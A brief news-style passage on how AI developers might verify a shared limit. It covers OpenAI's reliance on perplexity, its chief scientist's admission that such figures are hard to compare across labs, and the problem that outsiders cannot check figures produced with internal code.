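Any shared limit needs a measure that outsiders can check. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so nobody outside can verify them. Until outsiders can verify such figures, a developer that keeps to a shared limit has to trust that its rivals are doing the same.
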